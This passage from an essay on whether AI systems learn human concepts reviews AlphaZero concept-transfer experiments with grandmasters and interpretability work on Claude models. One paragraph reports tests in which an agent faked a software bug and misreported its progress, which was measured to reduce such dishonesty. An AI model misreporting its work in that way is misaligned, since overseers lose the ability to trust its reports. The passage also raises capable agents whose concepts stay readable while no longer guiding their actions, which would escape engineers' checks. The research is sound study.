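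In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) measured how well human concepts fit AlphaZero's internal representations. For each concept, they looked for a direction in AlphaZero's activations along which examples of the concept scored higher than other positions, then tested it on new positions. A random direction would order the positions correctly about half the time. In one late layer, the directions they found did so 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a set of chess puzzles, and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. About ten labelled positions were often enough to find the direction for a piece.

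Those ten positions are encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which needs concepts that people can point out with a few examples. But pieces are an easy case, because AlphaZero receives their locations as input.

Chess as a whole is also a fairly easy case for finding shared concepts, because AlphaZero has the same board, moves and goal as a human player. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without the game. Once a learner has the game, it is less surprising that it finds such concepts useful for winning. Still, the chess results rule out imitation as the explanation for the resemblance, which is hard to do in any study of a language model.

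### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people might not. They began with positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, so that the better move probably depended on something learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had explored. They looked for a list of numbers v that satisfied

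v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's internal state along the chosen continuation and z⁻ its state along a rejected one. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours simple explanations. Each such v was a candidate concept.

Many candidate concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

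The surviving concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them through puzzles. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The grandmaster who saw the puzzle moved the bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero's detour weakens Black's position by drawing the pawn forward, although it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, this weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop four moves later and still stand better, in a position that would otherwise be lost.

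Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles at each stage | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
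| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. That is a substantial rise, but no control group of grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. After seeing a dozen solutions, the grandmasters might have come to expect slow, surprising moves in general without learning any particular concept. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers did include such a comparison when they trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, and random positions helped much less. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says the grandmasters' results "suggest" an improvement, where the preprint said "show".

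One grandmaster didn't seem to learn a concept that involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed it in one afterwards. In other cases, grandmasters mentioned the right move in their notes and then played something else.

The study makes it likely that people can learn some new concepts that nobody can easily put into words. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers chose ones that were easy to teach to another network. The high rejection rate doesn't mean that the rejected concepts were beyond human understanding, since many were familiar or too narrow to be useful.

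### Concepts that change what a model does

A system can contain a concept without using it, so the most informative experiments change the concept and observe what happens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, h, for each token in the text. The researchers measured how a small change to h affects the corresponding list in the final layer, h_final, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts:

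J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying h by J estimates h's contribution to the model's final layer, and the model's last step turns that estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. It also gives each word a direction in the model's internal numbers, so a researcher can replace one word's direction with another's.

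In one test, a model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, similar replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

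A concept should also work in more than one context. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave the Chinese capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, replacements succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

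Gurnee and colleagues then built a representation of each concept by another method and split it into a combination of a few word directions from the lens and a remainder. They replaced each part separately in two experiments. In the first, the model named an item it had chosen from a category, and a replacement succeeded if the substituted item became one of the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the model answered questions with a hidden step, and a replacement succeeded if the model's top answer changed as expected.

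| | Naming a chosen item | Question with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the representation's variance in word directions | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when replacing that part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when replacing the rest | 5% | 28% |

Even the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the word directions. Most similarity scores would therefore depend mainly on the part that had little effect on the answers.

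Some concepts that affect behaviour are moral. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles when interrupted during a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on 27 cases in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", the score rose back to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model made no difference. On a second set of tests, removing a similar group of directions reversed only part of the improvement. Another language model graded all the answers.

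So these models use human concepts internally. But the lens can find only concepts that have a one-word name in the model's vocabulary. It would miss any concept that people lack, and it detects "prompt injection" only as two separate words. Its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. The word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the models' internal activity.

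### Where machines and people come apart

Some of the other 90% may not be strange. Gurnee and colleagues used a second tool to break the activity into simpler features, and found that the features outside the word directions were mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping. People also lack names for most of what their own brains do when they parse a sentence.

Some of this unnamed processing uses information that people would put into words. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model's word directions while it read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every case, so a concept that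 can be read out of a model doesn't necessarily control the task at hand.

Line breaks are an even clearer case. The models can continue a passage and end each line at roughly the right width, which requires tracking the line's length in characters. No numbers appeared in the lens while they did this, and replacing the counts had no effect. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and replacing a count in the forties with one in the sixties changed the answer. A person typing would probably judge the width by eye, so the models' method may have no familiar human counterpart, although people understand what it tracks. The circle that some language models use for days of the week is similar in this respect.

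The poor results for number words may be another difference. Gurnee and colleagues suggest the model may calculate with small numbers outside the word directions or represent them in a form that doesn't match any single word.

AlphaZero seems to differ from human players mainly in how it combines and weighs concepts. The new concepts were strongly linked to human ones such as space and king safety. AlphaZero gave less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switched more readily between the two sides of the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rely on rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero learned its own estimates of when each concept matters. In the terms used for the gardener and the poisoner, AlphaZero and human players would share many of the features φ and differ largely in the weights w.

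They also present evidence that AlphaZero represents things that humans don't. They ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions that each set occupied. In the raw input, the human games occupied slightly more (730 against 728). In the layer that supplied the new concepts, AlphaZero's games occupied about 5% more (8,269 against 7,857). This is suggestive, but a direction isn't necessarily a concept, and because the test only compares games, it may miss ideas that grandmasters understand but rarely play.

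Machines may also blur distinctions that people make. Part of AlphaZero reduces a position to a single number, its expected result. Directions for individual pieces worked slightly less well there, getting the order right 95% to 98% of the time. Schut and colleagues speculate that this part may group bishops and knights together.

A difference in what AlphaZero learned to value could matter more. A tired human player in a winning position often prefers a quick, simple win to a long, complicated one. AlphaZero may represent this difference somewhere, but its training didn't penalise slow wins, so it gave AlphaZero no reason to prefer the simpler one. Similarly, the designers of greenhouse controller B penalised poor harvests but not residues.

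### Other data and other senses

Language models can't provide a strong test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because they learn from text that people wrote. If a model uses the concept of a spider, it may do so because of how the world is structured, or because it learned the concept from us. Models trained on photographs have a milder version of this problem, since people choose what to photograph and how to frame it.

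AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it still used human rules. Evidence from models with other kinds of input is also limited. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens identified a protein's biological function while a model processed its raw sequence, which no human sense can detect. But the model had also been trained on what biologists write about proteins. Kareer and colleagues found overlap between representations of human and robot data, which is mildly encouraging, although those robots used ordinary cameras and followed human instructions.

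Models that predict the effects of actions would be a better test, since an agent has to act on the world as well as describe it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that research on the hypothesis has focused on vision and language and left action-predicting models largely unexplored. It proposes to test whether learning to predict the effects of actions makes models' internal representations converge.

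How closely human and machine representations resemble each other may depend on the kind of concept. According to *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an agent that has learned to recognise dogs or tables reliably is unlikely to move on to stranger concepts, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. People have replaced most of the basic concepts of physics since ancient Greece but have hardly changed their concept of a dog.

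That would be fairly good news for alignment, because many of the things people value are everyday ones, such as friends and food. An agent could adopt an exotic theory of physics and still keep the concept of a person. The danger described in the essay is an ontological crisis in which an agent stops treating human beings as a real category. "Safe to eat" also falls between the two kinds. A tomato is easy to recognise, but judging whether it will harm someone depends partly on theories of chemistry and disease, which an agent might replace.

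### Results that would favour each side

A good test would need agents that never learned from human text or human-made pictures. Researchers could reuse the simulated greenhouse from the translation test with a series of increasingly capable agents whose sensors detect ions, sound or infrared light. They could reward the agents for several tasks that don't involve naming things, then count how many labelled examples it takes to find each of a list of human concepts, from "plant" and "ripe" to "poisonous", in each agent. They would also need to replace one concept with another inside the agent and check whether its actions change accordingly. Finally, they would need to run the same tests on untrained networks with the same design.

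The natural abstraction hypothesis would gain strong support if the number of examples needed fell as the agents improved, if agents with different sensors ended up with the same concepts, and if replacing those concepts changed what the agents did. The opposite prediction would gain support if human concepts became easier to find up to about human ability and then harder beyond it, or if more capable agents stopped using the concepts to choose their actions, which an engineer would miss by only reading out the concepts, since they would remain readable.

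Researchers could improve the chess study in a similar way. They could randomly sample all the concepts that help AlphaZero win, without first selecting those that are easy to teach, and compare grandmasters who study them with grandmasters who study unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. If people with plenty of time could learn most of the sample, a machine could be far better than any human at a task and still use concepts that people can learn. If they learned very few, AlphaZero would be an example of an agent whose concepts are mostly beyond what people can learn, even though it plays on the same board, by the same rules and with the same aim as we do.
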